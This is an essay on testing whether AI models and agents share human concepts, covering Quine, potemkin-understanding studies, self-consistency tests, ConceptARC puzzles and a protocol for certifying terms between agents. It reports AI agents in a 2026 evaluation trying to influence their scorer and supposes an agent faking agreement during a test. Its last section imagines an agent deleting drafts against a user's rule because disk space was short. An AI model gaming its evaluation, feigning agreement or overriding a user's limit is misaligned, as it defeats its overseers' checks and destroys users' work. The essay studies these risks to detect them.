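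In *On the Computation of Meaning, Language Models and Incomprehensible Horrors*, the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett (2023), not to be confused with the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, argues that two organisms can understand each other's meaning only if they can affect each other, have similar feelings, experiences and preferences, and are reasonably good at making decisions. If something with completely different preferences affected us, we might misread its intentions or fail to notice that an organism was there. He concluded that the language models of 2023 did not mean anything by their output, because no feelings drove them.

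This requirement seems too strict for some concepts. Two agents probably don't need similar feelings to agree about which numbers are prime. Similar feelings matter more for "painful" or "delicious", and perhaps for "high-risk", since two agents may agree on the odds of an accident but not on how bad it would be. Dogs and apes have bodies and surroundings enough like ours to make many rival concepts unlikely. Language models are trained on a lot of text about bodies but don't have bodies like ours, so we can't assume that a word such as "heavy" guides their actions as it guides ours. An alien's body could differ from ours in ways that would be hard to guess, so the tester should find out what the alien can sense before choosing the objects.

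### Testing inferences as well as sorting

Two concepts can give the same answers about every object shown so far but support different inferences. If one cube is the same colour as a second, and the second is the same colour as a third, the first must be the same colour as the third. This inference can fail for "looks alike". Suppose the tester lines up 20 cubes, each very slightly paler than the one before. An agent might sound the tone for every pair of neighbours and stay silent for the first and last cubes. These answers are all correct if its tone means "looks alike", but at least one must be wrong if it means "same colour". An agent that means "same colour" and grasps this should check the neighbours again.

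Counting can help in a similar way with rabbits. One rabbit has many parts, so the linguist could ask how many gavagai there are. Quine's defenders can reply that the number words may also mean something else. But a rival translation then fits the answers only if we reinterpret several words at once, in ways that happen to compensate for one another. Such a translation is still possible, but it is harder to believe that anyone actually speaks like that.

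These tests require the agent to follow a chain of reasoning and to have agreed signals for words such as "not" or "how many". Few animals have learned enough signals for many tests of this kind, so a failure would be weak evidence about the animal's concept. An alien that could do engineering could presumably draw inferences, if we could agree on the signals. Language models can state inferences about colours in fluent English, but the tester would have to check whether they apply the same concept when they sort things.

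### Agreement over a range and the claim that there is no fact

A tester who has used these methods can report, for example, that the agent used the tone for "same" as the tester would, for rigid objects between 1 and 10 centimetres across, in daylight, with every combination of matching and non-matching colour, shape and size. Any claim about larger objects is a prediction, though it may be a very good one if the rival concepts that would give different answers are all far-fetched. If the agent will work with heavy objects or in the dark, the tests should include those conditions so that the tester doesn't have to rely on a prediction.

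Quine's sceptical conclusion is that there is no fact about what the agent means, rather than that the tester might never find it out. He accepted that translation works well in practice and that we have good practical reasons to choose "rabbit".

The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that evidence never completely settles any scientific theory, yet we still accept that there are facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that translation has an additional problem, because two translators could agree on a complete theory of the physical world and still disagree about what a native speaker believes. One might take him to believe that same theory, and the other might take him to believe a very odd theory that makes the same predictions. They would still disagree even if they knew every physical fact, so Quine thought that neither could be right.

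The reply works only if the physical facts that the translators agree on leave the choice open. Dolan (1967) argued that Quine's conclusion does not follow, because his criteria for judging translations leave out much of the relevant evidence. Robert Kirk objected that if correct translation requires only matching the sentences about what people can see, the sceptical conclusion already follows and the argument about rival theories adds nothing. If correct translation requires more than that, the conclusion doesn't follow.

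Another objection appeals to self-knowledge. If Quine is right, there is also no fact about whether I myself mean rabbits or rabbit parts when I say "rabbit". Simon Blackburn, John Searle and Hans-Johann Glock all found this unacceptable, because people ordinarily know what they mean. The objection would not persuade Kripke's sceptic, who asks what that knowledge consists in, but it does show that agreeing with the sceptic would mean giving up something as basic as knowing what we mean by our own words.

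Davidson accepted that many interpretations can fit the same evidence, but he thought there were still facts about meaning. He compared the interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperature. For example, we could take "Rome" to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" to apply to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. "Rome is a city in Italy" would still be true. This comparison is a good answer for rabbits and rabbit parts, but it does not help with "same" and "same colour", since a red cube and a red ball are the same colour but not the same. The tester needs another trial to tell which of those two concepts is being used.

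In his response to the sceptic, Kripke accepted that no fact about a person taken alone makes "plus" mean addition. But he thought we are entitled to say that someone means addition if their answers agree with the community's often enough for us to rely on them. A tester who reports agreement over a range is making a very similar claim. A sceptic may still doubt it, but the same doubt applies to the tester's colleagues and to the tester's own use of "same", so it is no reason to distrust the agent behind the wall in particular.

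## Testing whether a language model can use the concepts it defines

The tester doesn't have to establish signals with a language model first, because it already answers in English. The quickest communication test is to ask it to define the concept. If a person explains clearly what a haiku is, we expect them to recognise one and, with some effort, to write one. A model's definition is weaker evidence, since its training text contains many definitions of "haiku" and it could reproduce one without being able to apply it. To confirm that the model can use the concept, the tester therefore asks it to sort, write and alter examples.

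### Why an exam that works for people may not work for a model

We trust exams even though they cover only a tiny fraction of the questions one could ask about a concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that we can do so because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question is enough to expose the mistake.

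Their framework makes this precise. Let *X* be the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An *interpretation* is a function *f* from *X* to {0, 1}, which gives 1 to the strings it counts as valid and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A *keystone set* is a minimal set of strings *S* such that

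if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

A person who answers every question in the keystone set correctly must have the concept. Suppose people only ever understand "haiku" in one of the first four ways in this table.

| What the test-taker counts as a haiku | Poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 | Poem with lines of 7, 5 and 5 | Poem with lines of 5, 7 and 5 that mentions Tuesday |
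|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of 5, 7 and 5 (correct) | No | No | Yes |
| Lines of 5, 8 and 5 | Yes | No | No |
| Any three lines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Any three lines with 17 syllables in all | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lines of 5, 7 and 5, but never about Tuesday | No | No | No |

The first two poems form a keystone set because, among people, only those with the correct interpretation would reject both, so a teacher could stop testing there. The interpretation in the last row would also lead to rejecting both, but it misclassifies a valid haiku about Tuesday. Teachers don't test for this misunderstanding because no person has it, but a model might have one just as strange.

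Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the Potemkin villages, which were supposedly just façades. A model has it if its interpretation agrees with *f*\* on every string in a keystone set but differs from it on at least one other string. Each string where they differ is a "potemkin".

Keystones are a valid test for models when *F*ₗ, the set of interpretations that models might have, equals *F*ₕ, the set that people might have. This condition is slightly stricter than necessary, because the exam would still work if models had fewer misunderstandings than people do, as long as they had no new ones. But teachers compiled their list of rival concepts from long experience with students, and a model's concept may not be on it.

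### Correct definitions and failed applications

To find out how often this happens, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to define a concept and, when the definition was correct, tested whether the model could use the concept. They tested seven models released in 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques such as the haiku and the slant rhyme (a near rhyme), nine came from game theory, and eleven were psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. Of the models' 224 definitions, 94.2% were correct.

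There were three ways to use a concept:

- *Classifying.* The model had to decide whether an example was a true instance. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples, and psychologists labelled Reddit posts for biases.
- *Generating.* The model had to produce an instance that met extra conditions. One prompt might ask for an example about friendship that used dialogue and included the word "gravity".
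- *Editing.* The model had to turn an instance into a non-instance or the reverse, for example by completing a haiku with a part missing.

The *potemkin rate* is the share of these questions that a model got wrong when it had defined the concept correctly. For classifying, the researchers doubled the share so that guessing would score 1. The overall rate was 0.55 for classifying, which means the models misclassified about 27.5% of the examples, and 0.40 for both generating and editing.

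In one exchange, GPT-4o explained correctly that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then wrote lines that didn't rhyme and, when asked whether they rhymed, answered that they didn't.

The averages hide large differences between subjects. On game theory, Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generating task, while Claude 3.5 failed 22%. Claude 3.5 failed none on psychological biases. Each concept had only one generating task, so a model's score in any one subject depends on about ten answers. The editing average mostly reflects game theory, which supplied 630 of the 791 answers.

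Some failures may also have had little to do with the concept. One type of prompt asked for a game whose equilibrium required a player to choose the first action with a specified probability. A student who understood that nobody in an equilibrium gains by changing strategy alone could still get the algebra wrong, and the error would count as a failure to use the concept.

### Whether people would have done better

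One of two objections that Mancoridis and colleagues discuss is that a correct definition may be too little evidence of understanding. We might not believe that a student understands the quadratic formula until we have seen them apply it a few times. The researchers simulated longer exams, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications, and counted a concept as understood if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. Passing a longer exam predicted understanding only modestly better than a definition alone. But ten out of ten is a hard standard. A model that answered each question correctly 90% of the time would meet it only about 35% of the time.

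The other objection is that people might fail these tasks too. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with selected mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. They did not report how people scored on the same items. This is a serious gap because the argument depends on a difference between models and people. A student can learn the definition of "anacoluthon" (a sudden break in the grammar of a sentence) the night before an exam and be unable to spot one the next day. If this is common, a definition is not a keystone for people either, and the models' failures look much less strange.

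The gap matters most for the psychological biases, which the models were generally worst at classifying. In one post, a young man worries because his girlfriend is secretive and guards her phone. The question is whether he shows "naive cynicism", the assumption that other people's motives are more selfish than one's own. Three psychologists voted on each such question, and the majority decided the answer. It would have been useful to know how often one psychologist disagreed with the other two, because that would give a rough human error rate on the same items.

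Researchers also disagree about whether models fail in ways that people don't. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* supports the view that they do, and suggests that their odd patterns of failure may reveal something essential to what we mean by "concept". *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that many of the failures critics cite against language models have close counterparts in human behaviour, and that knowing a rule does not imply being able to apply it consistently. Giving people and models the same questions would help settle this.

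### Asking a model to mark its own work

Hiring experts to label answers is slow, so Mancoridis and colleagues also used models to check themselves. They first tested for incoherence. A model wrote five true and five false instances of each concept, then judged in a separate query whether each one was an instance. This test detects conflicting ideas of a concept but not a consistent misunderstanding, because the model's judgments would still match its examples. The researchers again doubled the rate of disagreement, so a score of 1 means no better than chance.

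The full automated procedure is more general and needs no prepared list of concepts:

1. The model answers a question from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. If it is right, the test continues.
2. It writes five new questions about the same concept.
3. It answers each new question.
4. It also writes a version of each answer with a subtle error.
5. In a separate query, it grades the answers. It should mark the original answers correct and the altered ones incorrect.

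Every unexpected grade counts as a potemkin. In one example, Claude was asked how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It answered that they are third cousins, which is right because their nearest shared ancestors are great-great-grandparents. When Claude graded this answer, it did not endorse it.

| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing | Incoherence | Automated procedure |
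|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| All models | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.62 |

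(The averages in the last two columns also include two OpenAI models, o1-mini and o3-mini.)

The average of 0.62 for the automated procedure means that about 31% of the grades were not the expected ones. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound, because the procedure misses cases where a model gives a wrong answer and then approves it. It is a lower bound only if every unexpected grade reveals a misunderstanding of the concept. Some may be arithmetic errors. Others may arise in the fourth step, if the model's "subtle error" leaves the answer correct and the model then rightly marks it correct.

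The two self-checks also rank the models differently, so they can't both be measuring a single quality called understanding. Claude 3.5 was among the most incoherent models on the first but had the lowest failure rate on the second. o3-mini was nearly perfect on the first (0.03) but worse than average on the second (0.66).

Incoherence is also a problem for the framework, which describes an agent's concept as a function that gives each string one fixed answer. A model that offers a pair of words as a slant rhyme and then denies that the pair is one has no single interpretation to compare with *f*\*.

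DeepSeek-R1 shows the opposite pattern. It almost never contradicted itself about its own examples but failed about half of the editing tasks, so a model can be coherent and still often be wrong.

### Twelve tests of consistency

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) studied this in more recent models. It measured *generator-evaluator consistency*, which is how often a model's later judgment of its own output agrees with the instruction it followed to produce that output. This matters because companies increasingly have models check their own work. If a model applies one idea of "urgent" when it writes medical advice and another when it reviews the advice, the review is of little use.

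Mancoridis and Hitzig tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models themselves named the concept behind each of a set of exam and workplace questions, which produced 491 concepts. The researchers then applied twelve tests, for 3,951 results in all. In two of the tests, the model changes a multiple-choice question so that a different answer, such as "none of the above", becomes correct, then tries to solve the changed question. In the other ten, it writes examples, explanations or lists, and later judges them. The researchers corrected each score for chance in the usual way, so that 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

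| What the model had to write | What it later had to judge | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A valid example of the concept | Is this a valid example? | 0.89 |
| An invalid example | Is this an invalid example? | 0.67 |
| A right answer with a right explanation | Are both right? | 0.66 |
| A right answer with a wrong explanation | Is the answer right but the explanation wrong? | 0.58 |
| A right answer with an incomplete explanation | Is the answer right but the explanation incomplete? | −0.08 |

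Models differed a lot, and newer ones were not always better. GPT-4o recognised every one of the wrong explanations it had written, while GPT-5 did no better than chance (−0.05). When asked to produce invalid examples, Mistral Large later judged only 28% of them invalid. The results were fairly repeatable. Mancoridis and Hitzig ran 200 of the tests five times each, and on average 92% of the runs agreed with the most common result.

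The consistent answer is "yes" in every row of the table and in the five similar tests that the table leaves out. A model that always answered "yes" would therefore get a perfect score on ten of the twelve tests without applying any concept. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated consistency from a tendency to agree. It would help to make "no" the consistent answer to half of the questions, for instance by asking whether an example that should be invalid is valid.

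The scores also exclude questions that a model answered incorrectly in the first place and tests that it refused to take. GPT-5.2, for instance, refused to give a wrong explanation of how often a 56-year-old should exercise. The refusal was reasonable and does not show whether the model has the concept.

### Why consistent models made more medical mistakes

Mancoridis and Hitzig tested whether more consistent models are more reliable, using 215 physician-confirmed mistakes that language models had made in simulated medical conversations. In one case, a patient with heart disease reported chest tightness and asked whether it was anxiety. The model replied that the symptoms fitted anxiety, and advised emergency care only if certain warning signs appeared. The physicians thought it should have given urgent safety instructions straight away.

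For each model and each of 49 medical concepts, such as "seizure" or "triage", the researchers calculated the share of related mistakes that the model repeated. If a mistake involved three concepts, a third of it counted towards each. They then estimated how this share varied with the model's consistency, holding constant its accuracy on ordinary medical exam questions (90% on average). They left out Gemini 3 Pro because Google had withdrawn access to it.

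More consistent models repeated more of the mistakes. The estimated coefficient was 1.116 on the log-odds scale. If one model repeated 30% of the mistakes, we would expect a model with a consistency score 0.3 higher to repeat about 37%.

The association holds between models, but there were only nine. It is significant at the 5% level (*p* = 0.036) after correcting for the similarity of results from the same model, but such corrections tend to overstate significance with so few models. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes about that concept (*p* = 0.66). The study also can't show that consistency causes mistakes.

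The result depends heavily on the test with incomplete explanations. Without it, the coefficient falls to 0.617 and is no longer significant under the same correction (*p* = 0.24). Mancoridis and Hitzig liken a model that approves its own incomplete explanation to one that omits a warning to a patient. But this test counts such approval as inconsistent, so if the two behaviours are similar, we would expect consistent models to make fewer mistakes. A tendency to agree could explain the result better. A model that readily answers "yes" would score well on consistency, and might also too readily accept a patient's suggestion that chest tightness is only anxiety. This is speculation, though the reversed questions would test it.

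Consistency doesn't guarantee correctness, because a consistency test compares an agent's interpretation with itself, not with *f*\*. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will write one that way, count the syllables and approve it every time. Someone who knows the right pattern but sometimes miscounts will be less consistent, because they will reject some of their own poems on a second look. A tester can use inconsistency as a warning, but needs an outside standard to find out whether a consistent agent has the right concept.

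### Right answers from an unintended rule

A model can also reach the right answer using a concept other than the intended one. ConceptARC is a set of visual puzzles designed around 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that people solved 91% of these puzzles and GPT-4 solved 25%.

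By 2025 the best models had caught up with people. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave 480 of the puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. When the grids were presented as text, with a digit for each colour, o3 got about 76% right, compared with 73% for people on their first attempt. But Beger and colleagues also asked for the rule behind each answer, and sorted the rules by whether they used the intended concept, fitted the examples in an unintended way, or were wrong.

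In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted every example but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In another puzzle, the solver had to pick the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occurred least often and take the second smallest. This gave the right answer by luck, so a tester who checked only the answer would have wrongly counted it as a pass.

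| Solver | Share of right answers that came with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|
| o3 | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 19% |
| People | about 7% |

The true difference between people and models may be smaller. Beger and colleagues couldn't classify about 19% of the rules people gave with right answers. If all of those were unintended or wrong, the human figure for such rules would be 26%, though that seems unlikely. People also saw the puzzles as pictures, so colour numbers couldn't mislead them. Beger and colleagues accept that people might use similar shortcuts if they had to work from digits. Researchers had taken high scores on such puzzles as a sign of humanlike abstraction, and the paper's main point is that the scores alone don't justify this.

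An unintended rule is a rival concept, and the researchers agree that it isn't a mistake in itself. A tester can separate it from the intended concept by renumbering the colours. The answer should stay the same if the model uses the intended concept, but change if it sorts by colour number. This test would be a useful addition because a model may not have followed the rule it stated. Beger and colleagues checked for this and found that the answer matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined.

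With pictures, by contrast, scoring only the grids would have underestimated how many concepts the models recognised. The model o3 solved only 29% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so they could have the right idea and still draw the wrong answer.

### Questions that the model may have seen before

The ConceptARC puzzles have been public since 2023, so later models may have trained on them and memorised the answers. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven models for memorised solutions by making small changes to familiar logic puzzles. The models rarely adjusted their reasoning to the changed version, and some improvements in newer models applied only to the original wording.

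New puzzles are a better remedy than altered ones. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that makes puzzles in the style of ConceptARC. It combines a scene, a rule for selecting objects and an action to apply to them. For example, it might take a scene with a hollow rectangle and some markers, select whatever lies inside the rectangle and colour it green. They used the program to make 1,600 new puzzles, 100 for each of the 16 concepts, and checked them all by hand.

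The language models solved 54% of the old puzzles on average but only 31% of the new ones. Memorisation may explain part of this drop, but the new puzzles may also be harder. In the old counting puzzles, for example, the answer was usually a separate bar, while in the new ones it is coloured stripes drawn over the grid. An independent annotator could name the intended concept for 97% of the new puzzles, so the concepts are recognisable, but this doesn't measure how often people would get the answers right. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give old and new puzzles to people who have seen neither, then compare the models' scores only on old and new puzzles that those people found equally hard.

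Each new puzzle has ten test grids, so the experiment also shows how reliably a model applies a rule. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. It got at least one grid right in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. Mondorf and colleagues take this as a sign that the models don't solve the puzzles robustly. Still, 23% is much higher than the roughly 1% expected if the model had an independent 63% chance of solving each grid. The model seems to have found a rule that works on all ten grids for some puzzles and a partial or unreliable one for many others.

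"Same", the concept tested at the wall, was one of the hardest. Qwen3.5-27B solved 36% of the grids about "same and different", compared with 83% of those about "center".

Mondorf and colleagues also tested whether the models' internal representations were more alike for pairs of puzzles that had something in common than for pairs that did not. In the middle layers of Qwen3.5-27B, this was true 73% of the time for puzzles with the same action, such as recolouring or moving objects, and 64.5% of the time for puzzles about the same concept, compared with 50% by chance. The model may therefore group the puzzles more by the action they require than by the concept the designers had in mind. The researchers note that they haven't shown that the model uses this grouping when it answers.

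None of these experiments included the leading closed models released since mid-2026. The potemkin rates come from models that were already old by then, the consistency scores stop at GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and Beger and colleagues write that they did not evaluate anything newer than o3 and its contemporaries. Mondorf and colleagues tested more recent models, but only ones that anyone can download and run. It would therefore be a mistake to quote any of these failure rates for a current model. Higher exam scores would not show that the problem has gone away, since the models of 2025 could define 94% of the concepts that they often failed to use. A tester can use the puzzle program to make fresh puzzles for each new model, which it cannot have seen in training.

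## Checking that a user and an AI agent act on the same concept

When a user tells an AI agent to flag high-risk cases, the right answer is whatever the user meant. A tester can't look that up the way they could look up what a haiku is. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) uses this instruction to show how two AI agents can agree on the words and still act on different concepts. A policy agent gives the instruction and counts any cause for concern as high-risk, but the execution agent flags only severe cases. Both assume they are enforcing the same policy, and nobody notices the difference until a case goes wrong. If the execution agent had the broader concept instead, it would flag large numbers of routine cases.

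A user and an AI agent could both define "high-risk" as "likely to cause serious harm" and still disagree about what is likely or serious, so the tester has to compare how each of them handles particular cases.

### Certifying one term at a time

Schoenegger and colleagues propose a protocol that makes this comparison for each term the agents use. It ignores whatever goes on inside the agents and looks only at which cases make them agree or disagree with the term, as in Quine's stimulus meaning. For a term such as "high-risk", it works as follows:

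1. The tester collects cases that both agents can inspect and gives each case a permanent identifier.
2. Each agent says whether the term applies to each case, or gives a neutral verdict.
3. Every verdict goes into a public ledger that nobody can alter afterwards, so an outsider can check the result.
4. The tester counts the *comparisons*, *k*, which are the cases where both agents gave a definite verdict, and the *contradictions*, *c*, where one said yes and the other said no.
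5. The tester divides *k* by the number of cases where at least one agent gave a definite verdict. This is the term's *coverage*.
6. The tester uses *c* and *k* to calculate an upper bound on the true rate of contradiction. The term passes if this bound is no higher than a chosen threshold and the coverage is no lower than a chosen floor.

Terms that pass make up the *certified core*. The agents may use other terms for exploring ideas or for minor matters, but they base important decisions only on terms in the core.

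Suppose the tester tries 100 cases. Both agents are neutral on 10, only one is neutral on 30, and both give definite verdicts on the other 60. Coverage is then 60/90, or 67%. If the agents contradict each other once, the observed contradiction rate is 1/60, or 1.7%. With a threshold of 5%, the term still fails because the upper bound on that rate is 7.1%.

### How many comparisons a term needs

The protocol uses an upper bound because a short test can easily miss a real difference. Two agents that contradict each other in one case out of 20 will get through ten comparisons without a contradiction 60% of the time. The bound that Schoenegger and colleagues chose is a standard one, the one-sided Wilson bound. If *p* is the observed rate *c*/*k*, it is

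*u* = [*p* + *z*²/2*k* + *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*k* + *z*²/4*k*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*k*)

where *z* depends on how confident the tester wants to be. For 95% confidence, *z* is 1.645. If there are no contradictions, *p* is 0 and the formula shrinks to *z*²/(*k* + *z*²), or about 2.706/(*k* + 2.706). With 51 comparisons this gives 5.04%, just over a threshold of 5%, and with 52 it gives 4.95%. A term without any contradictions therefore needs 52 comparisons to pass.

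| Contradictions | Comparisons needed with the Wilson bound | Chance of passing if the true rate is 5% | Comparisons needed with an exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 6.9% | 59 |
| 1 | 87 | 6.4% | 93 |
| 2 | 118 | 6.2% | 124 |

The third column shows a small flaw in a theorem by Schoenegger and colleagues. The theorem states that if a term passes, its true contradiction rate is no higher than the threshold, with at least the chosen confidence. They derive this from the Wilson bound, which is an approximation and slightly too generous here. A term with a true contradiction rate of 5% has a 6.9% chance (0.95⁵²) of getting through 52 comparisons without a contradiction, but the theorem allows at most 5%. An exact calculation requires 59 comparisons, since 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8%, so seven more per term would fix the flaw.

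### What a certificate is worth

Even with an exact bound, the theorem is easy to misread in the same way as a *p*-value. It limits how often a bad term passes, not what share of the passing terms are bad. Suppose the tester tries 100 terms, of which ten never cause a contradiction and 90 have a true contradiction rate just above 5%. With 59 comparisons each, all ten good terms pass, and so do about four of the bad ones. About 30% of the certified terms would then be bad, although the tester asked for 95% confidence.

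The choice of cases matters more than either of these points. Suppose the execution agent flags 1% of cases as high-risk, and the policy agent would flag those and another 3%. They contradict each other in 3% of cases, so we would expect 15 contradictions in a sample of 500, and the term would pass at the 5% threshold. Yet the execution agent would miss three-quarters of the cases that the policy agent wanted it to flag. The agents agree so often because both leave nearly every case unflagged. Correcting for chance agreement, as in the tests on unresponsive patients, would reduce their score from 0.97 to 0.39. The tester should also include many borderline cases and many that at least one party would flag, and report the disagreement on those separately.

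Measuring coverage doesn't reveal this problem, because a "no" is a definite verdict. The coverage floor is also low. Schoenegger and colleagues set it at 10% in their simulations, so a term could pass even if one agent had no opinion on nine out of ten cases that the other had decided. An execution agent with no opinion about a case will probably not flag it.

### Simulated agents and two small models

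Schoenegger and colleagues first tried the protocol on simulated pairs of agents with six colour words. Each run had 1,000 cases, 400 to certify the words and 600 to measure how often the agents then disagreed. Random noise made each agent give the wrong verdict about 1% of the time.

| How far the agents' concepts differed | Disagreement using all six words | Disagreement using certified words | Average number of certified words |
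|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| On some words | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| Completely random | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

The middle row shows the most useful result. Restricting the agents to certified words reduced their disagreement to the level caused by noise alone. When the agents' concepts were random, the protocol correctly certified nothing in 95 of 100 runs.

The top row is less encouraging because the protocol rejected more than a third of the words even though the agents had identical concepts. If noise makes two agents contradict each other 2.1% of the time, they get through 52 comparisons without a contradiction only about one time in three. A longer test would miss fewer shared concepts. With 400 comparisons per word, the same agents would pass about nine times in ten.

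Certificates can also go out of date, for example after a company updates one of the models. When the researchers changed one agent's concepts partway through a simulation and left the core as it was, disagreement on certified words rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. Retesting the words on new cases removed the one that had changed and brought disagreement back to about 2%. The researchers also sketch a way to restore a removed word, in which the agent that has given fewer definite verdicts adopts the other's concept and both retake the test.

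The trial with real language models was much smaller. Schoenegger and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, on differently labelled examples of content moderation. The versions used six terms: "harmful", "misleading", "sensitive", "spam", "benign" and "escalate". Only "benign" and "sensitive" passed the threshold, which this time was 6%. Restricting the models to these two terms reduced disagreement from 5.3% to 2.6%.

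This shows that the protocol can run on real models, but the improvement is based on very few verdicts. The researchers measured it on 50 new cases. If they tried each term once per case, the two certified terms gave at most 100 comparisons, so a rate of 2.6% means one or two contradictions. One more contradiction would have removed much of the gain. The remaining terms are also of little use to a moderator, who could no longer call anything harmful or ask for it to be escalated. In a real system, "high-risk" could easily fail the test, and the user would then have to define it better or do without it.

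### Phrases, honest answers and actions

The protocol certifies single terms. Schoenegger and colleagues point out that two agents could agree on "high" and on "risk" but not on "high-risk". The risk of disagreement also grows with the number of terms a decision depends on. If three terms each cause a contradiction 5% of the time, independently, the agents will disagree on at least one in 14% of cases. A term such as "sensitive" can also mean one thing in medicine and another in politics, so a certificate covers only the kinds of case that the tester tried.

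The agents must also give honest verdicts. Schoenegger and colleagues concede that an agent could pretend to agree during the test and later act on a different concept. They thought such planning was probably beyond the systems of early 2026, because the agent would have to recognise the test, keep up the pretence and switch concepts afterwards. That judgement now looks weaker, because in the summer of 2026 AI agents in an evaluation worked out how they thought their scorer would judge them and tried to influence the result, as described below.

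An agent that honestly and correctly calls a case high-risk when asked may still fail to flag it during its ordinary work. The protocol tests only communication. To test action as well, a tester can send the same cases through the agent's normal queue, unannounced, and note which ones it flags. Any case that the agent called high-risk but did not flag is a mismatch between what it said and what it did.

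### When one of the two is a person

Two AI agents can answer thousands of questions overnight, and neither has more right than the other to decide what "high-risk" means. A human user can't answer that many questions, but has more right than the agent to decide what the word means.

People don't always give the same answer twice. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked people what they would do in everyday dilemmas with four options each, and repeated five of the dilemmas with the options reordered. Participants made the same choice only 69.4% of the time. Verdicts on risk may be steadier, but if a user gives an unintended verdict in even 3% of cases, an agent with exactly the user's concept would get through 52 comparisons without a contradiction only one time in five. The tester should therefore ask the user about some cases twice. If the agent disagrees with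 the user no more often than the user disagrees with himself, the remaining contradictions are no evidence of a different concept.

The user's concept is also the standard, so the agent has to adopt it even if the user has judged only a dozen cases. The rule for recovering lost words would work badly here because it favours whichever side has given more definite verdicts, which would nearly always be the agent.

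On the other hand, a user and an agent can talk. A travel agent who is asked for a flight to Springfield will probably ask which Springfield. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Beyond Message Passing*, a survey of 18 protocols that AI agents use to exchange messages. The protocols deliver messages and check their format well, but offer little support for asking what a message means or confirming that the receiver has understood it. Designers mostly handle both through the instructions they write for each agent.

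A good question can replace many comparisons. An agent that has to flag high-risk cases could describe two cases to the user, one that will probably lose £20 and one that has a tiny chance of losing £1 million. A user who would flag only the first cares about probability, and one who would flag only the second cares about how bad the outcome could be. A user who would flag both thinks a high probability or a severe outcome is enough, and one who would flag neither thinks a case needs both. If the user has never thought about this before, the question helps to settle the concept more than it reveals an existing one, so the agent should check it again on later cases.

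### An agent that states a limit and acts outside it

Suppose a user and an agent have done all this, and the agent can state its limits correctly but still exceeds them. The agent may never have had the concept, but there are at least two other explanations, and the right remedy depends on the explanation.

Suppose a user tells an agent that is clearing space on a company's computers to delete only temporary files. The agent repeats the rule correctly, then deletes a folder of unfinished drafts. It may have a different concept, such as "not opened this month", which happens to include the drafts. It may have the user's concept but have failed to apply it, because it assumed that everything on that disk was temporary and never checked the folder. Or it may have recognised that the drafts were not temporary, but overridden the rule because the disk was nearly full.

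| What the tester does, using copies of the files | Different concept | Concept not applied | Concept overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the agent, outside the task, if the drafts are temporary | Says yes | Says no | Says no |
| Asks the same question just before the agent acts | Deletes them | Keeps them | May still delete them |
| Runs the task again with plenty of disk space | Deletes them | Deletes them | Keeps them |

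If an agent's concept differs from the user's, a better definition should help. An agent that doesn't apply its concept needs a check at the moment of action. Neither fix will do much for an agent that overrides the rule. That agent needs different training, or a system that blocks the deletion unless the user approves it.

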